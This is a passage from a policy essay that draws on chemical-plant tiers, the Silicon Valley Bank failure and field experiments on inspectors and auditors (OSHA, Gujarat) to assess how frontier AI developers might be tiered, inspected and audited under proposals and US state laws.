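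European law makes it harder for a site to avoid a tier by holding several hazardous substances, each below its own threshold. The operator divides the quantity of each substance by its threshold and adds up the results for substances with the same type of hazard. If the total is 1 or more, the site is in that tier. For example, a site with 6 tonnes of chlorine has 0.6 of the lower-tier threshold. If it also has half the threshold quantity of another gas that is toxic to breathe, the total is 1.1 and the site is in the lower tier.

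It is hard to say how many owners deliberately stay below the threshold. If many European operators were shrinking to avoid the rules, the number of Seveso sites should fall. A European report available on IPEX, a document exchange for national parliaments, shows that the number rose slowly but steadily up to 2018. But the EU admitted new members and listed more substances during those years, so the increase could hide a good deal of avoidance.

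Differences in accident records between the levels also reflect more than the effect of the rules. Program 1 excludes any process with a recent off-site accident, so it would have a cleaner record than the other levels even if its lighter duties did nothing for safety. Program 3 includes the refineries, where more can go wrong. A fair test would compare similar plants on either side of a threshold.

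### West Fertilizer and the unlisted substance

On 17 April 2013, a fire at the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas, set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. The company kept the fertiliser in wooden bins inside a wooden building, close to homes and schools.

West Fertilizer was in the EPA's Risk Management Program only because it also stored ammonia. Ammonium nitrate was not on the EPA's list, so the company's plan covered an ammonia leak but not the ammonium nitrate that exploded. The federal workplace standard for highly hazardous chemicals did not list ammonium nitrate either. A separate security programme did list it, but the company had never reported its stock to the officials who ran that programme. The EPA left ammonium nitrate off its list when it revised the Risk Management Program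 in 2017 and 2024.

The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012) does list ammonium nitrate, but might still not have covered the site at West, which had roughly 40 to 60 tons. The directive has four sets of thresholds for the substance. The lower and upper tiers start at 1,250 and 5,000 tonnes for fertiliser grade, but at only 10 and 50 tonnes for material that fails the specification, which may explode more easily. The stock at West could therefore have been far below the lower tier or close to the upper one, depending on its grade.

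How well a hazard tier works depends on which hazards regulators list and how they measure the danger. At West, the wooden bins and the nearby homes mattered at least as much as the tonnage, and no threshold for ammonium nitrate accounted for either. Lawmakers listing dangerous AI capabilities could make the same mistake. They would surely include hacking and help with biological weapons, but might omit the capability that causes the first disaster.

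### How bank supervision works

American bank regulators set tiers largely by total assets. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation* has one group for the eight most important American banks, a second for other American banks with at least $100 billion in assets, and separate groups below that for regional and community banks.

A standing team of examiners monitors each large bank all year, reading internal reports, meeting managers and examining one area after another. Small banks get a full examination every 12 or 18 months. In September 2026 the agencies raised the size limit for the 18-month cycle from $3 billion to $6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026).

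Examiners rate banks from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and give an overall rating. The ratings are not public and depend heavily on judgement. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness said that Silicon Valley Bank's ratings were often unrelated to its actual risk. The NRC's old grades for reactors drew similar complaints.

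After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter rules for banks with $50 billion or more in assets. A 2018 law raised that threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply the rules to banks above $100 billion. In 2019 the Fed used this power to create four categories, based mainly on size but also on risky funding and foreign business. Category IV has the lightest requirements.

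The Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* explains that supporters of the 2018 law thought it matched the rules better to the risks, while opponents expected it to benefit mainly the banks whose rules it loosened.

### Silicon Valley Bank outgrows its tier

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets tripled from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, according to AnalystPrep. The bank put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were above the insured limit, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. They withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and California's regulator closed the bank the next day.

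The table follows the bank through the tiers, using mainly the Fed's own review. The last two rows are duties that arrived too late.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Examiners begin raising problems with governance and risk management but rate management "satisfactory", as they do again in 2019 and 2020. The bank no longer has to run its own yearly stress test. |
| February 2021 | The bank moves from the regional group to the large-bank group and gets a new team. |
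| Late 2021 | The new team concludes that governance and risk management are inadequate for a bank of this size. |
| January 2022 | Monthly liquidity reports begin. |
| August 2022 | Examiners downgrade the bank for the first time. |
| Third quarter of 2022 | Category IV liquidity rules take effect. |
| March 2023 | The bank fails. |
| Late 2023 | A reduced version of the main liquidity requirement would have applied. |
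| 2024 | The Fed would have run its first stress test of the bank. |

The bank's managers failed first. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the review, they had not built suitable controls for a $50 billion bank, let alone one of $200 billion. But the tier system also reacted slowly. A bank crossed a threshold only when its average assets over four quarters did, and it then had a long transition period before the new duties applied. These delays are reasonable for a bank that grows by 5% a year, but this bank tripled in size in two years.

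The change of supervisory team added to the delay. The Fed's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023) found that regional supervision had not adapted as the bank grew larger and more complex, and that the handover to the large-bank team was ineffective. The new team took about a year and a half to downgrade the bank. Cleary Gottlieb's *Recent bank failure reports point to increased scrutiny of US banks* notes that Michael Barr, then the Fed's head of supervision, wanted supervision to keep pace with a bank's growth and to carry over better when a bank moves from one supervisory group to the next.

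Even after the downgrade, the examiners' response was weak. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. The Fed was still working on another downgrade and on an informal enforcement agreement it had been drafting for more than seven months. Bank examiners had to argue for each step. The NRC's Action Matrix avoids some of this delay by specifying in advance what follows from a bad result.

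### Was the law or the supervisor at fault?

The Federal Reserve (2023) published the review in April, about seven weeks after the failure. In his covering letter, Barr blamed the bank's managers and board first, and said that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. The review also blamed the 2018 law and the Fed's 2019 rules for weakening the requirements on the bank.

The best evidence on the rules is the Federal Reserve's calculation of how the bank would have done under the old ones. The main liquidity rule requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals under stress. The old rules would have applied the full version to the bank because it had more than $10 billion of foreign exposure. The bank would have held 91% of the required amount in December 2022 and 83% in February 2023, a shortfall of about $14 billion. It would have passed the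 reduced version that was due to apply in late 2023.

The old rules would also have made the bank count $1.9 billion of losses on its bonds, which would have cut its main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, still well above the minimum. The Fed would have run its first stress test of the bank in 2020 instead of 2024, but the main scenarios in those years assumed low or falling interest rates, and the bank was hurt by rising ones.

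The old rules would probably not have saved the bank once the run began, because an extra $14 billion is about a third of what customers withdrew in one day. The better argument for the old rules is that disclosing a shortfall every quarter might have forced the managers to change course in 2022. Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the Fed as saying that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient. The Fed also noted that the bank might have kept its foreign exposure below $10 billion to avoid the old rules.

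Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, commissioned a second review from an outside firm, Starling. In preliminary findings released in September 2026, Starling blamed supervision. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's main weaknesses by March 2022, but some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain. Starling found that the 2018 changes had not caused the delays. In further findings in November, reported by EconoTimes, Starling credited the staff with substantial action but said it had not fixed the problems. It blamed divided authority between the Fed's board in Washington and its regional banks.

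Both reviews involved people with a stake in the findings. Barr had run supervision since July 2022, so he was partly judging his own department. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators pointed out that Bowman had voted for the deregulation that earlier reviews blamed. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to Starling's links with Randal Quarles, who ran Fed supervision when the 2019 rules were written, and said the new findings appeared to "rewrite history".

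The reviews disagree mainly about why the examiners acted as they did. According to JD Supra's *FRB, FDIC and GAO release reports*, the 2023 review said that pressure to reduce burdens on banks had raised the standard of proof for examiners and slowed them down. Starling also found that examiners waited for certainty, but attributed this to a longstanding culture of risk aversion. Starling's finding about the delays does not show whether stricter rules would have made the bank stronger.

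The supervisors seem more at fault for the failure, since by 2022 they had the information and power they needed to act. But the 2018 law and the rules that followed removed requirements that would have applied even if examiners were unwilling to confront the bank. A regulator that expects its staff to hesitate should value such requirements.

### Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating the company

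*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), an influential proposal that draws partly on financial supervision, argues that the law should apply to large AI developers as companies, instead of being triggered by the features of a particular model. As an illustration, it suggests covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year or plans to this year.

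Their main target is the training compute threshold, such as the 10^26 operations in US state laws. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly trained with far less compute than that. Models like this perform better when given more computing time per question, which a training compute threshold does not measure. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computation used to generate training data, and two states with the same threshold could decide differently. A developer could also arrange its training to stay just below the threshold, which might not make anyone safer, unlike a chemical plant cutting its stock of hazardous chemicals.

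Ball and Ramakrishnan also say that many risks don't come from any single model. A developer may guard its secrets badly, hire a saboteur or combine two models that are fairly safe separately. The 2026 break-ins support this point, because the worst failures were organisational. A duty on the company would also apply whether the model was finished or still in training.

They compare AI with banking because financial products change quickly and a lapse in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to approve drugs one at a time. An AI system in wide use is more like a bank because it needs constant monitoring.

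Silicon Valley Bank shows a weakness in that comparison. Regulating the whole company did not help when its tier lagged behind its growth and supervisors hesitated. The proposal would address part of the lag by counting planned spending, which would cover a fast-growing developer in the year it expands, but the regulator would depend on the developer's own forecast.

### The case for triggers based on the model

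A model can be dangerous whoever trained it. Suppose a developer spends $300 million a year, copies the leaders' methods and releases an open-weight model that is as good at hacking as the best closed models were six months earlier. The $1 billion test would not cover this developer, even though criminals could download the model and use it. The public could be at greater risk from this model than from a more capable one that a large company monitors closely.

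Ball and Ramakrishnan accept much of this. They say that if dangerous capabilities spread widely, regulating large developers will still be necessary but may not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They are more confident about deliberate evasion. If a developer split its spending among subsidiaries, a rule like the one banking law uses for companies under common control would treat them as one company.

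Their best argument against a capability trigger is that it would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. A chemical company can weigh its chlorine, but an AI developer learns what a model can do only by testing it, and experts disagree about how to interpret the tests.

A regulator could reduce this problem by setting a low compute threshold above which developers must have their models tested, preferably by someone else, and then using the results to decide which safeguards each model needs. The threshold would cover many developers, but it could be fairly crude because crossing it would only trigger a test. This approach would still miss some small models, and the regulator would need testers whose results it could trust.

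Size would still be useful for deciding where to put inspectors. A regulator with thirty good inspectors can keep standing teams at four or five large developers but not at twenty, and the largest developers have the most internal activity that outsiders cannot see. The regulator should start watching a fast-growing developer before it reaches the top tier, and should pass on any open findings when a new team takes over.

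Neither type of trigger would cover a testing contractor such as Irregular. The Program 3 rules for chemical plants have a section on contractors, and an AI law could similarly make each developer responsible for the firms that test its models.

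## What field experiments show about inspectors and auditors

A tier system decides which companies get the most attention from a regulator, but that attention may or may not make them safer. Simply comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones doesn't help much to measure the effect. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Singleton and Li, 2017) points out that inspectors deliberately go to dangerous workplaces, so the inspected ones can have more injuries than the rest even if every visit does some good.

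The best way around this is to choose at random who gets inspected. Regulators in the United States and India have done so, mostly with factories. In India, researchers have also tested a different way of choosing and paying private auditors.

### Random inspections in California

California's workplace safety agency routinely picks some companies in high-injury industries at random for inspection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) matched each of 409 companies picked between 1996 and 2006 to a similar company in the same industry and region, then compared how injuries changed in the two groups.

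Injuries fell by about 9% after an inspection, relative to the matched companies, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The researchers found no change in sales, payroll, employment, credit ratings or the chance of going out of business. With 409 pairs, they could have missed a small loss, but a large one looks unlikely.

The study is weaker because the researchers never saw the list from which the agency drew its random names. They had to build the comparison group themselves, and it may include some companies that the agency picked but inspectors never visited. The US Department of Labor therefore rated the causal evidence as only "moderate" in a review under the same title, although it accepted that the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections.

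### A federal lottery

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) kept its lists of workplaces to inspect. Each year it surveyed tens of thousands of workplaces in hazardous industries and put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and about 7,000 more on a secondary one. If a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, OSHA's software randomly chose which ones to inspect. Inspectors arrived unannounced, walked through the site, discussed hazards with managers and usually fined the company if they found violations.

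*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used this lottery to study the lists from 2001 to 2010. The sample had 6,977 cases in which the software picked a workplace and 9,164 in which it did not. The paper estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the paper's estimate that this was worth about $125,000 per inspection, 35 times OSHA's cost.

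The 9% may be too high. Researchers can analyse the same data in many ways, so careful ones commit to a method in advance. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a review by the study's funder, reports that under the method chosen in advance, serious injuries fell over four years by 3% at the workplaces that the lottery picked, or by 4% at those that inspectors actually visited. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this large about 7% of the time, so the funder called the finding highly suggestive but not yet strong.

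Part of the gap between 4% and 9% exists because about a quarter of the workplaces that lost the lottery were inspected within the next three years anyway, which made the two groups more alike. The lottery raised the share of workplaces inspected by about 56 percentage points, and dividing the 3% by 0.56 gives an effect of a little over 5%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from other differences in the analysis, such as the longer follow-up in the published paper. An inspection probably prevents between 4% and 9% of serious injuries, which is still a good return on a visit that cost OSHA about $3,400.

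Both studies would mislead if inspections changed what companies record. The federal injury figures come from employers, and an employer who wants to avoid another visit might report fewer injuries. OSHA audits a random sample of these reports and can impose large fines for false ones. Johnson and colleagues also concentrated on injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, which are harder to hide. The California study used workers' compensation claims instead and found a similar effect, which makes it less likely that underreporting explains the results.

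### Choosing better sites

OSHA chose which workplaces to inspect using injury rates from a single year, two years earlier. A workplace can have one bad year by chance, and it may have fixed the problem by the time an inspector arrives. Johnson and colleagues estimated how many injuries the same number of inspections would have prevented under three other rules for choosing workplaces.

| How OSHA could have chosen sites | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual programme |
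|---|---|
| Most injuries in the past, averaged over four years | 1.9 times as many |
| Most injuries predicted by a machine-learning model | 2.1 times as many |
| Largest reduction predicted by a machine-learning model | 2.2 times as many |

The simplest rule achieves most of the benefit, and an inspector can explain it to a factory manager who objects. OSHA could have done almost twice as well by looking further back in its records, without any new technology.

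These are estimates of what would have happened, and OSHA has not run a trial of the new rules. Companies might also adapt once they understood how OSHA was choosing which workplaces to inspect. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, their summary in The Regulatory Review, the researchers add that inspections don't always do the most good at the workplaces with the worst records, because some managers respond to inspectors and others don't.

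An AI regulator that copied the four-year rule directly would penalise developers that search hard for incidents, as Anthropic did. OSHA's 2025 targeting rules partly address this problem. According to Claims Journal (2025), they cover workplaces with high or rising injury rates, workplaces that fail to submit their figures, and workplaces whose rates are markedly below the industry average. By the same logic, an AI regulator should inspect a frontier developer that reports no incidents while its competitors report several a year.

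### Publicising one company's violations

An inspection can also change the behaviour of companies that the inspector never visits. In 2009 OSHA's regional offices began issuing a press release whenever the fines from an inspection passed a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a company fined $41,000 was probably much like one fined $39,000, except that OSHA told the local press about the first. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to measure how the publicity affected other workplaces nearby.

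According to Johnson's 2017 draft, the effect was that later inspections found 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. There were also fewer serious accidents. OSHA had not made the cutoff public, so companies could not easily have arranged to stay below it.

The published paper estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the effect of one press release. This figure is much less certain than the 73%. The draft gave a figure of at least 40, and Johnson told Safety+Health in *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020) that his calculation involved some assumptions. The estimate depends on how far the effect spreads, and he counted about 311 later inspections in the same industry within 31 miles of a publicised workplace.

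Johnson found that press releases also led to improvement where unions were strong but not where they were weak, which suggests that employers feared what their workers would do with the news. Unions are rare at frontier developers, but many staff could get a job at a competitor within weeks, which may give them similar power.

Another difference is that frontier developers already follow scandals at their competitors, while the managers of a poultry plant in Georgia may never have thought much about OSHA. OpenAI's announcement in July 2026 prompted Anthropic to search its own records. This looks like the effect Johnson measured, though it was one case and the news came from a company rather than a regulator. A regulator could strengthen the effect by publishing the penalties it imposes after inspections. It would need to keep voluntary reports of near misses confidential, because publishing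 those too would discourage companies from making them.

### Twice as many inspections in India

Sending out more inspectors may not be enough, despite what the American results might suggest. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat on a sample of 960 industrial plants. They doubled the inspection rate for about half of the plants, and the extra visits had to go to plants at random. Compliance with the pollution limits rose only slightly.

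The explanation is that officials, left to themselves, already sent inspectors overwhelmingly to the plants they suspected most. Half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those officials expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. The regulator also kept serious penalties mainly for extreme polluters. Random visits usually went to plants that were somewhat over the limit, so the inspectors' reports led to very little. Duflo and colleagues estimated in a 2014 draft that the average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the group with extra random visits as in the other group.

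Duflo and colleagues then built a mathematical model of the regulator and the plants, using the experiment to estimate its main quantities. In the model, inspections of plants that officials choose reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This result depends on the model being roughly right, since nobody ran an experiment that took that choice away from officials.

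The same study found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Officials knew enough to find many of the worst plants but still missed a good deal, so the study doesn't justify relying on inspectors' instincts alone and dropping random inspections.

The Gujarat result is also compatible with the American one. OSHA chose workplaces at random from a shortlist of those with very high injury rates (more than five times the national average on the primary list), so a random visit nearly always went somewhere dangerous. OSHA also usually issued a fine when it found violations, including moderate ones. In Gujarat, the extra visits went to ordinary plants and mostly had no consequences.

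An AI regulator would start with published frameworks, a few incident reports and some reputations, all of which can mislead, whereas the Gujarat officials knew who the worst operators were. In its first years it should therefore visit every frontier developer about equally often, add some unannounced checks, and shift its effort toward the worst developers only as it learns who they are. Moderate failures should also have consequences, such as a deadline for repairs, because if the regulator acts only on near-disasters, most of its visits will change nothing.

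### The auditors of Gujarat

The trial most relevant to current plans for AI also took place in Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that this system was largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true level was typically higher. They reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for fine particles, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

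The trial covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old arrangement. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator made several changes at once:

- The regulator assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant could no longer shop for a lenient one and an auditor could no longer win business by being lenient.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee. The plant had no say over the money, and the fee was high enough to cover proper measurements.
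- Independent technicians went back to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the readings, so an auditor who made up a number ran a real risk that someone would notice.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by a modest average of about a fifth of a standard deviation, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. This fits the findings of the inspection experiment. The regulator punished extreme polluters, so they had the most to lose from a truthful audit.

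Some auditors worked in both groups during the trial, and they reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules than at the plants with the old ones. This is probably the most useful result for anyone designing an audit system, because it shows that the problem was who paid the auditors and who might check their work, rather than a shortage of honest people.

The trial cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. The accuracy bonus came a year later, when auditors also had more experience of the new system. A government that adopted only the central fund could not count on the 80%. The trial also lasted just two years, and over ten years auditors and plants might have found new ways to help each other.

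### Choosing and paying an AI auditor

Frontier developers now mostly choose their own outside testers and decide what those testers can see. The White House requires them to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, which on its own would reproduce Gujarat's old arrangement. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators may face a conflict of interest when developers pay them. In 2025, a group of evaluators proposed minimum conditions for independent work, including limits on fees that depend on the result.

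The fullest account of what an audit should involve is by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal deployment, information security and safety decisions, because harm can come from a model that never reaches the public. Since audits vary so much in depth, they also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell a reader how much confidence an audit deserves:

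- Level 1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak about a particular AI system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for all frontier AI.
- Level 2 gives the auditor more non-public information, depends less on the company's word and looks at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
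- Levels 3 and 4 require the auditor to take still less on trust. At Level 4 the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

The levels are a good way to stop a company from presenting a shallow audit as thorough. They also show how much AI auditing has to improve, since no existing method could rule out the kind of deliberate deception that Boeing employees practised on the FAA. But the recommended level rises with a developer's capabilities, so a careless developer behind the leaders would get the audit that relies most on its own statements. A regulator worried about uneven competence should instead require a developer with a poor record to meet Level 2, even if its models are a few months behind.

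To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors but don't choose one in their main recommendations. They also want an organisation to audit the auditors, modelled on the US body that inspects accounting firms. Several of them work for organisations that test AI models and would gain business from mandatory audits, though that doesn't make the proposals wrong.

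Judging by the Gujarat trial, disclosure and waiting periods are the weaker measures on this list. Plants in Gujarat already paid their auditors openly. Behaviour changed under a package of reforms that stopped plants from choosing and paying their own auditors and added a second measurement.

### ARI's three phases

A proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, comes closer to the Gujarat package. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* is a blueprint for a federal law covering developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI believes that no healthy market of independent verification organizations (IVOs) exists today and that the government therefore has to do the examining itself at first.

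In phase one, government teams test the models and inspect each developer's safety practices. In phase two, each developer also chooses an accredited IVO for each area of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. In phase three, two IVOs examine each area, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government. An area of risk moves to the next phase only when an official certifies that enough qualified IVOs exist, which might never happen.

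| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, trial | ARI, phase two | ARI, phase three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the private examiner | the plant | chance | the developer | the developer picks one, the government the other |
| How the fee reaches the examiner | directly from the plant | from a central fund | from a fund run by the regulator | from a fund run by the regulator |
| Who checks the work | nobody routinely | independent technicians, at random | government examiners in the same area | the other IVO, and the government for a share of cases |

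ARI distinguishes two kinds of examination. IVOs can check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, but only the government may decide whether that framework meets federal standards. Government examiners also keep doing some of the work in every area, so that they can repeat an IVO's tests and don't lose the skill.

Several smaller rules protect the IVOs' independence. No IVO may get more than a set share of its revenue from a single developer, and IVOs must rotate. If two examinations of the same developer differ markedly, the regulator reviews both, and an IVO that acted in bad faith can lose its accreditation. IVOs can also be sued for negligence once the government relies mainly on their work, and a good result never protects a developer from liability.

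ARI's phase two is the weak point. A central fund pays the fee, but the developer still chooses the IVO, so a lenient IVO can expect more work. The government's parallel examination should catch some of this leniency, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that the prospect of a second measurement matters. It would be safer for the regulator to assign the IVO from the start, at random among those qualified in that area. Phase three would at least show whether the IVOs developers choose are systematically more lenient than assigned ones.

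The cap on the share of an IVO's revenue that can come from one client will also be awkward in such a small market. Suppose ten developers pay equal fees, each IVO works in one area of risk and has no other income, and the cap is 20%. An IVO then needs at least five clients. Each area has ten jobs in phase two, enough for only two IVOs, and twenty in phase three, enough for four. A looser cap would allow more competition but make each IVO more dependent on its biggest client. ARI says the cap should suit the size of the market but doesn't give a number. Large auditing or testing firms with income from other industries would ease the problem.

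### RAND's compliance models

A private market for auditors is only one way to organise the checking. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, examines seven American systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Drawing on these and on interviews, it sets out three possible systems for AI developers and compares them with voluntary cooperation. It covers the protection of models against theft, misuse and tampering, a narrower subject than ARI's.

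| Model | Who has to comply | Who checks | Security achieved, according to Mitch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | every developer of high-risk models | government inspections and audits, plus government testers who try to break in | high |
| Authorisation for federal use | developers that want federal contracts | third-party assessors | medium |
| Industry certification | developers that choose to join | third-party auditors, then an industry committee | medium to low |
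| Voluntary cooperation | nobody | no formal check | low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements. They run in the opposite direction for the burden on industry, which is heaviest under government-enforced standards. Mitch and colleagues don't recommend a single model. They think the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous frontier AI is likely to become.

When developers vary in competence, coverage matters more than the RAND ratings suggest. The second and third models rely on developers to opt in, and the careless ones have the least reason to. Federal contracts give some companies a strong reason to opt in, but they give DeepSeek none. If the two careless developers in the earlier example stayed out, most of the accident risk would remain even if the other eight had perfect security.

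The first model is also the only one that makes government testing of the defences compulsory. Voluntary cooperation could include such tests, but only for developers that want them. A break-in test works much like a repeat measurement in Gujarat, because the result depends on whether the testers reach the AI model's weights, not on the company's paperwork.

### From hundreds of plants to a dozen developers

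These experiments all involved hundreds or thousands of workplaces and measured common outcomes such as injuries, violations or pollution. But frontier AI has perhaps a dozen developers, and the harm that worries governments most has not happened yet.

There are too few frontier developers for a regulator to simply copy the California study. Suppose a regulator inspected six of twelve developers at random, and each developer had two near misses a year on average. The six uninspected developers would have about 12 near misses a year in total, and if inspections worked as well as they did in California, the six inspected developers would have about 11. But chance alone would typically shift the difference between the groups by about five a year in either direction. The regulator would need to run the experiment for about 80 years to clearly distinguish the effect from chance.

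The regulator could learn faster by randomising individual audits. Auditing twelve developers separately on five areas of risk would take 60 audits. The regulator could assign the auditor at random for 30 of them and let the developer choose for the other 30, then recheck a sample of claims in each. If 30% of the audits by developer-chosen auditors contained a false claim of compliance, and assignment had the same effect as the Gujarat package, the regulator would expect about nine audits with false claims in that group and two in the group with assigned auditors. That difference could show up in the first round, although audits of the same company would tend to have similar results, which would make the finding less certain.

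Having few frontier developers to oversee also has an advantage, because an AI regulator could visit each one several times a year. OSHA and its state partners reach less than 1% of their workplaces in a year, so their effectiveness depends mostly on choosing the right ones. The AI regulator would instead have to choose what to inspect inside each company. Like OSHA, it could use random selection, shortlisting the riskiest activities (such as large agent tests or work by contractors) and inspecting some of them at random without warning. It could also follow the practice in Texas, where a violation at one plant leads to more enforcement at other plants with the same owner, so that a badly contained test in one team would lead to inspections of the company's other teams.

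Measurement is a harder problem. The Gujarat reforms worked because a second technician could put a probe in the same chimney and take a reading to compare with the first. Some facts about an AI developer can be checked the same way. Two examiners should agree on whether a test environment can reach the internet, whether anyone reviewed the logs, how many employees can copy a model's weights, and whether a published test score can be reproduced. The 2026 break-ins came largely from failures of this sort, so audits with random assignment and repeat checks would have had a fair chance of finding them.

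Other judgements can't be checked by repeating a measurement, as emissions from a chimney can. Two honest and capable auditors could disagree about whether a model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, or whether a safeguard would hold against a determined attacker for a year. A repeat audit would not show whether the first auditor was lenient or just read difficult evidence differently, and a bonus for accuracy would reward auditors for guessing what the second examiner will think. For this reason, ARI's plan to keep the question of adequacy with the government makes sense, though government examiners will find the evidence just as difficult.

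Random assignment is also harder. Gujarat's auditors did much the same work, whereas an expert in biological weapons may know little about network security. The regulator would have to draw at random from the few people qualified in each area, and some areas may have only one or two teams. Members of those teams may also want to work for a developer later. Random assignment doesn't address that conflict of interest, though waiting periods can limit it.

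The experiments also measured average behaviour, but the worst AI accidents would be rare and extreme. A factory that has 9% fewer cuts and falls after an inspection does not necessarily have a 9% lower chance of an explosion. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had a good record on the ordinary indicators while acid was eating through its reactor lid. An AI regulator could therefore prove that it had reduced badly contained tests without knowing how much it had reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

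## US state laws and the bills in Congress

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would create a national one. All four cover developers that train, or start to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and they place heavier duties on those that also have a lot of money.

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and a final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as using the same core template. Later that month, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the national bill, H.R. 9925, and the House referred it to two committees,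 according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The table below follows the legal texts: the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which passed the first chamber, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as introduced in July. The Illinois fines come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and California's start date comes from DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). News reports in November 2026 said the FRONTIER Act was being reworked, so its numbers may change.

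| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) | FRONTIER Act (not yet law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Most duties within a year of passage |
| Basic tier | Model above 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Same |
| Higher tiers | "Large": over $500 million revenue last year | Same | Same | "Large": over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months. "Very large": over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
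| Published safety framework | Large | Large | Large | Large and very large, to federal minimum requirements |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Large, every two years | Large | Large and very large, every year |
| Audit | None | None | Large, every year | Large and very large, every year; very large also need a licensed IVO |
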